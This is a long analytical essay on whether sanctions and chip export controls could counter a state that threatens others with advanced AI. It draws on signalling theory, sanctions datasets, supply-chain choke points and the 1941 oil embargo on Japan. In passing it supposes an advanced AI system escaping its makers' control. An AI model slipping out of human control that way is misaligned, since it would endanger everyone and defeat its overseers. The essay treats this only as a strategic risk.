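# Sanctions and chip export controls against a state that threatens with AI: effectiveness, resolve and escalation risk

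## What the threat is, and what sanctions and chip controls can do

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a state or coalition places on another state to weaken it or change its behaviour. Export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. In both cases, the state that imposes the restriction is called the sender and the state it restricts is called the target. According to a 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that researches arms and conflict, the United States has used export controls since 2018 to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, the chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A newer question is what sanctions and export controls could do against a government that threatens others with AI.

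A state makes a coercive AI threat when it demands something from others and says that AI will harm them if they refuse. Racing to build advanced AI may alarm other states, but it becomes coercion in this sense only when the racing state offers to stop in exchange for concessions.

A state can threaten to build a dangerous AI or to use one it already has. In a threat to build, a government says it will create a system others fear unless it gets its way. That system is usually artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, or its likely forerunner, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. In a threat to use, the government says it will use its existing AI against someone, for instance by attacking a power grid through its computers. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank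 study of US–China competition, similarly distinguishes a state on the cusp of AGI from one that possesses it. It adds that these phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. An outsider may then not know which threat it faces.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two fears that might make a state give in to such a threat. A rival that hurries may lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, and a rival that keeps control may gain enough power to decide other states' fate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that states would rationally see a rival's ASI project as a threat to their existence, but it assumes that ASI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this.

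The political scientist James Fearon rejects the claim that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An AGI-planned strike to disarm a nuclear power would be enormously complex, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by other means, such as smuggling. A nuclear state can therefore answer any coercive threat on a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over the United States or China.

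This seems right about a threat to use, at least between nuclear powers. It is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. It also applies less to a threat to build, since nuclear weapons deter a deliberate attack but not a system that escapes its makers. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its real powers. A threat to build could therefore work even if the system would have turned out less capable than feared.

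### Why chips matter most before the system exists

A state's threat to build an advanced AI system is only as credible as its ability to build one. Training such a system takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that chips supply. Anthropic, an AI developer that argues for tighter controls on China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium in the nuclear age. If the sender can cut off the supply of chips, the target needs longer to finish its system and has less to bargain with.

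A chip cut-off comes late when a state is threatening to use AI it already has. The trained model is a file the state already holds, and the chips that run it are already installed. An export ban stops only new shipments. Chip controls still matter somewhat because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a state's power will depend on how many chips it has to run its AI as well as on how capable the AI is. A shortage would limit how many copies the state could run, but it would probably not prevent a single damaging cyberattack.

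A threat to build advanced AI also has a weakness unrelated to chips. It implies a promise not to build if the state's demands are met, but advanced AI is commercially valuable, so the state would have good reason to continue in secret. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that others would struggle to check because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

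### Latency, and whether anyone has made the threat

A state can bargain without openly threatening anyone if it has latency, the ability to build a weapon or a dangerous system soon without having built it. Japan is the standard nuclear example, with a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium but no bomb. Other states can see how close a latent state is to building the weapon or system, and may offer security guarantees or concessions to keep it from doing so.

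Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, borrow the idea and propose that Europe acquire "AI latency". They judge that Europe cannot compete at the frontier, and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. They argue that Europe could afford the capacity to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it lost access to foreign ones. This would require a programme for adapting open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), shared data and computing facilities, trained people, governments practised in switching suppliers, and an agreed trigger, which they liken to NATO's Article 5. A coalition of willing countries would begin without waiting for all of Europe.

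Nobody would fear a "good enough" model, so this is latency as insurance. It helps a state bargain by making a cut-off hurt less, which weakens whoever might threaten one. It overlaps with the more menacing kind of latency, the threat to build, because the engineers and computing facilities that let a state replace a lost supplier are the same kind it would need, in larger numbers, to make that threat.

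No government appears to have openly made a threat to build, at least up to November 2026. This rests only on the absence of public reports, which would not show a demand that diplomats passed on in private. The closest public statements contain no demand. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 President Trump told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. Both statements concern getting ahead, and neither offers American restraint in return for a Chinese concession. *US accepts risk of human extinction, if it holds lethal AI weaponry*, a report by the Russian news agency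 TASS, relays a military expert's charge that the American elite tolerates risks to humanity so long as Washington controls military AI. That is a rival's account of American motives, and it contains no American offer or demand.

### Denial, punishment and the tools

The same measure can serve two different aims. Denial keeps the target from getting an input it needs, whether or not the target changes its policy. Punishment harms the target so that it will change its policy to end the harm. In a SIPRI backgrounder, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta make nearly the same distinction between export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation, and trade sanctions, which single out one state or end-user and seek a specific change in behaviour. They warn that the distinction has blurred because the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in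 trade talks with China.

Blurring the line between punishment and denial affects the target's calculations. Punishment requires assurance, a believable promise that the pressure will end if the target complies. Pure denial offers no such promise, because a sender that fears the target's AI will not want to restore its access to chips. But if the sender lifts a control in exchange for a trade concession, the target may conclude that denial was never vital and wait for another such deal.

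The available tools run from narrow to broad:

| Tool | What the target loses | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Controlled goods for one named company or institute | Denial |
| Chip and chipmaking-tool controls | New advanced chips, and the machines for making its own | Denial |
| Limits on rented compute | The use of chips in other countries' data centres | Denial |
| Financial sanctions | Payments, credit and assets abroad | Punishment |
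| Full embargo | Nearly all trade | Both |

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence. Chip controls cover whole countries and depend on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US rules. The foreign direct product rule extends these chip controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology.

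The export controls long did not cover rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier official guidance that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to its customer and so exports nothing. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule restricting such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China and other states under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce could also respond to third countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List entries.

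Severity in this ordering means harm to the target's economy as a whole. The order may be different for harm to its AI programme. For example, a ban on chipmaking machines could set an AI project back further than a freeze on bank accounts, even though the freeze does far more damage to the economy.

### Where the chips come from

Denial is possible because so few firms can do certain steps in making AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and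 Micron in the United States make all the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the logic to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins logic and memory into one working part, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at 90 per cent. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) lists six economies that account for most of the industry's value: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union and China. China has 24 per cent of wafer fabrication and 30 per cent of assembly, testing and packaging, but only 6 per cent of design. It has a choke point of its own earlier in the chain, because it produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts, according to Akimitsu.

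A supplier that controls such a step can exert more pressure by withholding the input than by raising its price. As Akimitsu sets out, if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the unit cost by θ per cent. Suppose gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost. Doubling its price would add roughly a tenth of one per cent, which chipmakers would hardly notice. But if the supplier stopped selling altogether and there were no substitute, production would stop. The serious measures in this field are therefore bans and licences, since a tariff on the same goods would do little.

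The step a sender chooses to restrict also determines who else is hurt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* finds that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost exclusively into AI, while the four AI chip designers it tracks used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Restricting high-bandwidth memory therefore affects little besides AI, while restricting all leading-edge logic wafers also affects phones and personal computers.

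No country controls the whole chip supply chain. For its export controls to work, the United States needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, or else rules that apply to their firms without their governments' consent. China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

### Before the project starts, and after

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something, such as "If you begin an ASI project, we will cut off your chips." Compellence is a threat meant to make the target stop or undo what it is already doing, such as "Your chips stay cut off until you shut the project down." Compellence is probably harder, because the target has to back down publicly and give up work it has already paid for.

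Denial and deterrence call for different timing. Denial works best when the sender imposes the full chip embargo early, before the target can stockpile. Deterrence requires the sender to hold something back, because it cannot threaten to cut off chips it has already cut off. A sender that starts with the full embargo slows the target's project, but must then threaten something more severe, such as sanctions on banks or general trade, or beyond those the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent.

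### What a state could hide

All of this assumes that the sender can see what the target has. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so undeclared material is a breach in itself, even before anyone shows what it was for. No treaty requires a state to declare anything about its AI, so an undeclared AI capability is one that a state conceals from its rivals without breaching any comparable duty.

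A state could hide chips, data centres, chip factories and models. Factories are the hardest to hide because they depend on a handful of suppliers; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chips. They may also be the most dangerous to miss, because a factory goes on producing for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty, singles out the risk that a country joins, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws. Data centres are easier to conceal, and a developer can spread one training run over several of them, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking each chip from the factory onwards. A trained model can be stored on a few drives, and no choke point in the supply chain affects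 it.

Judging a sanction or chip control used against this kind of threat means asking whether it denied the capability, whether it showed resolve, and whether it provoked retaliation, war or a hidden build-up. It denied the capability if the target ended up with less computing power, or got it later, than it otherwise would have. It showed resolve if the target came to believe that the sender would accept heavy losses and risks to get its way. Denial is often the hardest to establish, because it requires guessing what the target would have built if the sender had done nothing.

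## How economic restrictions signal resolve, and what studies of sanctions find

Rivals cannot observe a state's resolve, and its statements are poor evidence because a government with little resolve benefits from claiming to have a lot. A state that wants its target to take it seriously therefore needs a costly signal, an act whose costs a state lacking resolve would not accept.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to signal resolve. Leaders can sink costs, which means incurring them up front whatever happens afterwards, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty for failing to follow through, usually by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

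### When a ban is a signal

Suppose a government is considering a ban on chip exports. Success in the dispute is worth 10 to a resolute sender and 4 to an irresolute one, and both expect the ban to bring success. If the ban costs 2 in lost sales, both gain by imposing it, so a target that thought the two kinds equally likely would still think so after the ban. If the ban costs 5, the resolute sender still gains 5, but the irresolute sender would lose 1 and does not impose it, so a target that sees the ban can be sure the sender is resolute. Any cost between 4 and 10 would have the same effect.

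If each sender gives the ban only an even chance of working, the expected benefit is 5 for one and 2 for the other, so the range of losses that separates them shifts to between 2 and 5. The target would then have to guess the sender's expectations as well as its losses, so real bans are noisier signals than the example suggests.

Tying hands, by contrast, changes what the sender will want to do later. Suppose the target ignores the ban, and the sender's next step is a set of bank sanctions that would bring success at a cost of 8. The resolute sender would gain 2 by going ahead, and the irresolute one would lose 4. What they spent on the ban is gone either way, so the irresolute sender backs down. Now suppose its leader had publicly promised to go ahead and would lose 5 at home by retreating. Losing 4 is better than losing 5, so even the irresolute sender escalates. The pledge makes the threat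 believable, but it also means that neither sender will back down if the target keeps resisting.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands create a greater risk of war. Leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in the model's equilibria, and Fearon found it puzzling that they sometimes seem to bluff in practice. One possible reason is that real measures often sink costs and tie hands at once. Slantchev models military moves that do both in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, and bluffing is possible in that model. A chip ban is partly like these moves, since it costs the sender money and changes what each side can do later. Reiter (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, that governments value flexibility and mostly avoid tying their hands.

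### A ban the sender wants anyway

Chip controls have a further problem as signals of resolve. The worked example treated the ban purely as an expense, but a sender that fears the target's AI also gains from denial itself. Suppose slowing the target is worth 3 to any sender, resolute or not. The expensive ban then has a net cost of only 2, and the payoffs are the same as for the cheap one:

| Sender | Ban costs 2 | Ban costs 5 | Ban costs 5, denial is worth 3 |
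|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute (success worth 10) | +8 | +5 | +8 |
| Irresolute (success worth 4) | +2 | −1 | +2 |

If denial is worth 6, any sender gains from a ban costing 5, even if it expects no concession. The target can infer that the sender values its lead in AI, but it learns little about whether the sender would go on to sanction banks, endure a cut-off of minerals, or risk a war. It learns even less if the sender continues to license some sales.

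To show resolve, a sender would have to accept losses that exceed what it gains by denying the target technology. Keeping a control in place through serious retaliation would count. A reducible cost might also count, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) defines as one the signaller pays now and recovers only if it follows through. Bomb shelters for civilians, Quek's example, are expensive to build but reduce the losses if war comes. The economic equivalent would be a large stockpile of gallium, which is mostly wasted money for a government that intends to give way at the first sign of a mineral embargo. Quek also describes instalment costs, which a state commits itself to keep paying in future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Lost chip sales also recur each year, but a government can end those losses at any time by lifting the control, so they commit it to less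 than a base does.

### Why a target may fight a sender it believes

Costly signals help when the target underestimates the sender, but sometimes a target understands the sender well and still fights. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon called one such situation a commitment problem. Two states could strike a bargain that both prefer to fighting, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it, and the other knows this. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several apparently different cases to large, rapid shifts in power. An embargo causes such a shift if it succeeds in denying the target what it needs to build its power.

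Suppose a dispute runs over two periods, and the sender and target are dividing a total value of 1. In the first period, the target still has stocks of the embargoed good and can act, by force or with a crash programme. Acting leaves each side with 0.4, because the conflict destroys the remaining 0.2. If the target waits, the embargo will have weakened it by the second period, and the sender can then dictate terms that leave the target only 0.2. So the target acts, although an even split would have given each side 0.5. Japan in 1941, with its oil running down under an American embargo, is a well-known example.

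Showing more resolve does not help here and may make things worse. If the sender proves it will keep the embargo going for years, it confirms the target's reason not to wait. The costlier ban was the better signal in the earlier example, but it can be more dangerous here if it also weakens the target faster.

Assurance has to raise the target's value of waiting from 0.2 to at least 0.4. A promise of an even split does this only if the target sees at least a two-thirds chance that the sender will honour it (two-thirds of 0.5 plus one-third of 0.2 is 0.4). The sender can give away at most 0.6 without being worse off than in the conflict, and a promise of 0.6 works only if the target sees at least an even chance that the sender will honour it. If the target trusts the sender less than that, no promise the sender would want to keep is large enough.

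If the target gives up its chance to act in exchange for an immediate transfer worth 0.2 that the sender cannot take back, it ends up with 0.4 without having to trust anybody. Chips are awkward to offer this way because they are the capability the sender wanted to deny. Money or unfrozen assets would undermine denial less, though a rich target might not want them much. Access to rented chips in another country is a middle option. The sender can restore it quickly but can also withdraw it quickly, so the offer is less risky for the sender but reassures the target less.

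The sender could instead use ordinary deterrence, making acting worth less than 0.4 to the target. It could also tighten the embargo more slowly, so that the target loses less by waiting.

### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a commitment problem in which rivals fear the power a state would gain from its own AI. They ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which would give them less reason to attack first. The question matters for sanctions because a chip embargo widens the sender's lead. A sender that wants the target to accept the embargo quietly must credibly promise both to lift it if the target complies and not to exploit the lead gained in the meantime.

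In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader acquires an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to use it. Sunk costs can demonstrate resolve, but in the model they do not help the leader demonstrate restraint.

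Suppose, for illustration, that the preventive war would mean a loss of 3 for the leader, and that domination is worth 20 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 23, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive leader can therefore match any loss the restrained one is willing to accept.

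Tying hands works in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 20 in these numbers. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage could come close to that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments punish broken promises by withholding future cooperation, which a state that had outgrown everyone else would not much need.

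They name two problems that affect all such signals. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a state once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a state's intentions change, because officials come and go and power may alter what they want. A rival can therefore believe the present government and still worry about the next one.

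Patell and Guest think escrow is among the more promising remedies. The leading state would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its word. They suggest compute, since a state could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and still use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. It is unclear how many chips would be enough, and an aggressive leader might take them back by force. They also consider automatic penalties. The closest precedent they find is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

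All of this assumes a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would abuse it. Real rivals are uncertain on both points, and may expect to catch up eventually. Patell and Guest conclude that modest measures might then be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. This fits the arithmetic above, where the target needed only a two-thirds chance that the sender would keep its word, though even that is a lot to expect of a government whose chip supply has just been cut off.

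The American record on lifting sanctions gives targets some reason to doubt that concessions will bring relief. *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a CNAS study of American economic pressure (Kilcrease 2026), describes sanctions as tending to ratchet up, with Iran under the nuclear deal and later Zimbabwe, Syria and Myanmar as exceptions. Several presidents tried engagement with Cuba, but their successors usually reversed it, more because of voters in Florida than because of anything Cuba had done. In the 1990s Congress wrote the embargo into law, which made the threat to continue it credible but weakened later presidents' bargaining position, because a promise to lift it was nearly worthless.

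### How often sanctions succeed

The common claim that sanctions succeed about a third of the time comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. The second edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) covered 115 cases since the First World War and counted 40 as successes. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got the result it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

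In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 reported successes and accepted five. He judged that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others. He found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were indeterminate. That leaves five successes in 115 cases, or a little over 4 per cent.

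Much of this disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they had worked without force. A government that hopes to stop a dangerous AI project without a war is asking something closer to Pape's question, so his much lower count is more relevant.

Both counts include only sanctions that a sender imposed, so they leave out threats that worked. A target that expects sanctions to hurt enough to make it yield will usually do better to yield at the threat and avoid the damage, and the sender then doesn't impose them. Because of this selection effect, imposed sanctions fall unusually often on stubborn targets, and anyone who studies only those cases will underrate sanctions as a policy.

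To measure it, researchers needed data on threats as well as sanctions, which the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset provides. The dataset originally covered 1971 to 2000. Morgan and Bapat, who run the project, later extended it to 1945–2005 (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014, *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*).

Morgan and Kobayashi (*Talking to the Hand*, 2021) followed 625 sanctions threats in the TIES dataset to their outcomes. They counted a case as a success if the target gave in fully or partly, and excluded cases with missing information or no recorded threat.

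| Stage | Cases | Target gave in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 625 | 134 | 21.4% |
| Sanctions imposed after the threat failed | 285 | 93 | 32.6% |
| Both stages together | 625 | 227 | 36.3% |

In the other 206 cases the threat failed and the sender did not carry it out. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed 134 of the 227 successes. Including threats raises the success rate only from about 33 per cent to about 36, because it also adds the 206 empty threats. The selection effect is real, but on these numbers sanctions are not a dependable tool even after correcting for it.

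Ogrokhina's 2019 Kyiv thesis, *Analysis of Sender's Behavior and Its Ramifications in International Economic Sanctions*, reports success in 46 per cent of episodes at the threat stage and 38 per cent after imposition, the opposite order to the figures above. The difference may arise partly from whether a negotiated settlement counts as success. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues attribute the field's mixed findings to biased case selection and to results that change with the statistical model, so relying on any single percentage would be unwise.

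### Whether targets respond to threats as theory predicts

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether bargaining explains the pattern. They used an earlier model by Morgan and Anne Miers, in which the sender does not know whether the target is weak (it would comply once sanctions began) or tough (it would hold out). Weak targets sometimes pretend to be tough in the hope that the sender will back down, and senders sometimes impose sanctions to discourage this. In the model, imposed sanctions work at most half the time, which would explain their poor record even if neither side made a mistake.

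The model also implies that each side watches the other's costs and stakes. Threats should therefore work better when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, because the target will expect it to follow through. Morgan and Kobayashi found that such threats succeeded less often than others, counting an issue as important to the sender if it concerned preventing military action, resolving a territorial conflict, or stopping the supply of weapons to others. They also found that senders were more likely to impose sanctions when they expected them to be very costly to the target. The model predicts the opposite, because a target that has defied such a threat is probably tough. They found little support across six predictions, and suggest that researchers pay more attention to law enforcement and to how individual firms adjust.

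This doesn't refute the idea of costly signals, because the variables are crude and security disputes may be harder to win whatever the sender does. But an AI threat would clearly be a security dispute, so senders should expect the lower success rate. Threats were considerably more successful, however, when they specified what the target had to do, so "stop training models above this size" would be a better demand than "stop threatening us with AI".

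Morgan and Miers left out one kind of target that may fit chips better than either the weak or the tough kind. This target would concede to avoid a sanction but, once the sanction was in place, would rather endure it than concede. They considered such a target peculiar because most of the damage would have to occur as soon as the sanction began, and a sender seeking concessions has no reason to design a sanction it cannot usefully lift. A chip embargo could easily be such a sanction, because once a state has paid for its own chip industry and stopped trusting foreign suppliers, an offer to resume sales is worth much less to it. If so, threatening an embargo gives the sender more bargaining power than imposing one, and a sender that imposes one early to deny the state chips gives up that advantage.

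### Sanctions and the later use of force

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) found in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* that military force was significantly more likely after a sanction. This contradicts the hopeful view they tested, that sanctions show resolve and so make force unnecessary. Democracies were especially likely to end up in a militarised dispute with a state they had sanctioned.

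Their explanation combines Fearon's two mechanisms. Democratic leaders tie their hands when they speak publicly, because voters will hold them to what they say. But firms and voters also press them to design sanctions that cost their own country as little as possible. Such sanctions don't impress the target, yet the leader who imposed them has trouble backing down. Chip controls could create the same problem even when they cost exporters a lot, because the benefits of denying chips to the target offset the expense.

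Some of the statistical link between sanctions and fighting probably reflects how bad relations already were, since states sanction countries they are already quarrelling with, and a quarrel can lead to both. The link does not prove that sanctions cause fighting, but it is strong enough to make it risky to treat sanctions as a safe substitute for force.

Outside states may also pose a danger. *Sanctioning violence*, using data on pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, finds that a country under sanctions is more likely to face a militarised dispute with states that had no part in them. The paper's interpretation is that sanctions make other states less inhibited about attacking the target. This risk seems smaller when the target has nuclear weapons.

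### Twenty American cases

Kilcrease's CNAS study trades numbers for detail. It takes 20 cases of American pressure on other states:

- five older embargoes, on Cuba, South Africa and Iraq, and on Libya over terrorism and separately over its weapons programmes
- six modern sanctions campaigns, against Russia and North Korea, and against Iran and Venezuela in two periods each
- four technology controls, covering the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union, Chinese telecoms companies, Chinese AI and chips, and exports to Russia
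- five campaigns of trade coercion, against China in two periods, North America, Europe and the world at large.

Kilcrease rates each case as a success, a failure or mixed, according to whether the United States achieved its stated goal, and separately rates it on 11 criteria commonly associated with effective pressure. Two concern strategy: clear and realistic goals, and military force in reserve. Six concern design: a choke point, reversibility, an effect on the political incentives of the target's leaders, agreement among allies, participation by other countries, and competent enforcement. Three concern how long the pressure can last: international legitimacy, tolerable costs to the American economy, and avoiding countermeasures that would later weaken American leverage. Reversibility, which she defines as a link between the pressure and the target's behaviour, is the criterion closest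 to assurance.

Cuba is the clearest failure among Kilcrease's cases. The United States had been the island's largest trading partner, so it began with considerable leverage. Cuba then turned to the Soviet Union, which gave it $5 billion a year in subsidies, and to Canada and Europe, which kept trading with it. Military force did not help either, since the Bay of Pigs invasion and the American plots against Castro hardened his opposition. South Africa is a more favourable case, but Kilcrease credits sanctions with adding to pressure that already came from domestic resistance to apartheid and from investors pulling out as violence grew.

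Recent trade cases show why assurance matters. Kilcrease rates the worldwide tariff campaign since 2025 as mixed. Many governments made quick concessions, but the deals are fragile because the United States has not promised to refrain from further tariffs. She rates the tariffs on China as mixed for 2018–2025 and as a failure since then, partly because China retaliated and partly because Washington was using tariffs for many purposes at once. An offer to remove 10 percentage points in return for one concession is worth little when the total rate is several times higher and new tariffs may follow.

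Kilcrease's overall ratings also have Pape's problem, because they measure whether Washington got what it wanted, and readers have to look at each case to see whether economic pressure was the reason. She rates pressure on Venezuela since 2025 as mixed because the United States partly achieved its goal of regime change, but it did so with a military strike on Nicolás Maduro. She also chose her cases to vary in type, period and effectiveness, so the share of successes among them doesn't show how often economic pressure succeeds in general. Her 20 cases are far too few to separate the effects of 11 criteria, several of which tend to occur together.

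The study is more useful for the patterns Kilcrease draws from the comparison. Targets always adapt, so a sender should plan for adaptation and decide in advance what would count as failure. Any country that keeps trading with the target, whether ally or adversary, can undermine the pressure. Kilcrease also argues that the overall economic balance between two states matters more than any single choke point. That seems right for punishment, where the target can retaliate elsewhere, but less clearly right for denial. A state cut off from high-bandwidth memory goes without it however strong the rest of its economy is, although it may persuade the sender to resume sales by retaliating.

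### From small targets to a great power

Most sanctions in these datasets fell on countries much smaller than the sender or coalition that imposed them, and TIES ends in 2005, when China's economy was a fraction of its present size. A one-in-three success rate is probably too high for a great power, because it can retaliate, it can afford to replace lost supplies, and other countries have more to lose by joining in against it. The stakes are also higher than in the typical case if the demand is that it abandon an AI programme it regards as vital to its security. We can't tell from this how much lower the rate should be, but a planner who must choose a starting estimate would do better with one closer to Pape's than Hufbauer's when the goal is a major concession without the use of force.

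Selection effects also make the great-power cases hard to interpret. Governments rarely threaten a great power with severe sanctions, and when they do, relations are usually already bad. The few known cases may therefore be unusually difficult ones, which would make sanctions look less effective than they would be in a calmer dispute.

It is uncertain how well the findings on military force apply when nuclear weapons are involved. Nuclear weapons probably make a state that imposes sanctions less willing to follow them with an attack, so sanctions may raise the risk of force less than they do between ordinary pairs of states. But a war would do vastly more damage, so even a small increase in its probability could outweigh most of what sanctions achieve.

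The large datasets offer almost no evidence on denial. TIES records only restrictions that come with a demand, so it would omit a chip control meant simply to keep a rival behind. Such a control could delay the target by years without changing any of its policies. Whether it did would depend on what the target could stockpile, smuggle or learn to make, and evidence on that has to come from individual embargoes. Seven of Kilcrease's 20 cases are relevant because they concern pressure on Moscow or Beijing.

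## The oil embargo on Japan, 1940–41

The United States restricted its exports to Japan in steps from 1940, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the last step. Japan had held Manchuria, in north-eastern China, since 1931 and been fighting the rest of China since 1937. In July 1939 Washington gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, leaving Washington free to restrict trade from January 1940. The Export Control Act, which Congress passed in July 1940 as part of a national defence law, let the president withhold goods needed for American rearmament. That month Roosevelt restricted exports of aviation fuel, some lubricants and the better grades of scrap metal.

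In September 1940 Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina, Roosevelt extended the ban to all iron and steel scrap, and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, its alliance with Germany and Italy. Over the following months the United States added iron ore, steel and copper to its export restrictions.

The scrap ban limited Japan's steel production but did not deter Japan from expanding its occupation of Indochina. Record (2009) writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japanese steelmakers drew down their stockpiles and ran well below capacity, and that the ban prevented any significant expansion of steel output during the war. Okazaki and Okubo (2024) find in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* that the ban strengthened the hardliners in the Japanese army and navy. In late July 1941, Japan extended its occupation to southern Indochina.

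Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands did the same, and from 1 August American officials let no more oil through. Together these measures destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade, according to Record.

### How long the oil would last

Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil. According to Okazaki and Okubo, the United States supplied 76.7 per cent of Japan's petroleum imports in 1940, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) supplied 14.6 per cent. Losing both suppliers meant losing roughly 82 per cent of the oil Japan used (0.9 × 0.913).

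On 30 October 1941 the Planning Board, which coordinated Japan's war economy, gave ministers a forecast that assumed war would begin in early December and Japan would capture the southern oil fields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a monograph on Japanese war planning, gives the Board's figures for stocks and production, so the amounts used can be calculated by subtraction.

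| Year of war | Stock at start (million tons) | New production | Implied use | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

With no new production, the stock would have lasted 15 months at the first year's rate of use (8.4 ÷ 6.7 = 1.25 years). Peacetime use was lower, and Record puts the stock at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. A passage quoted in *The "Blood and Nukes for Oil" Wars* says that 50 million barrels were left in September 1941 and that the navy was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, which would have emptied the reserve in just under two years even without any other use.

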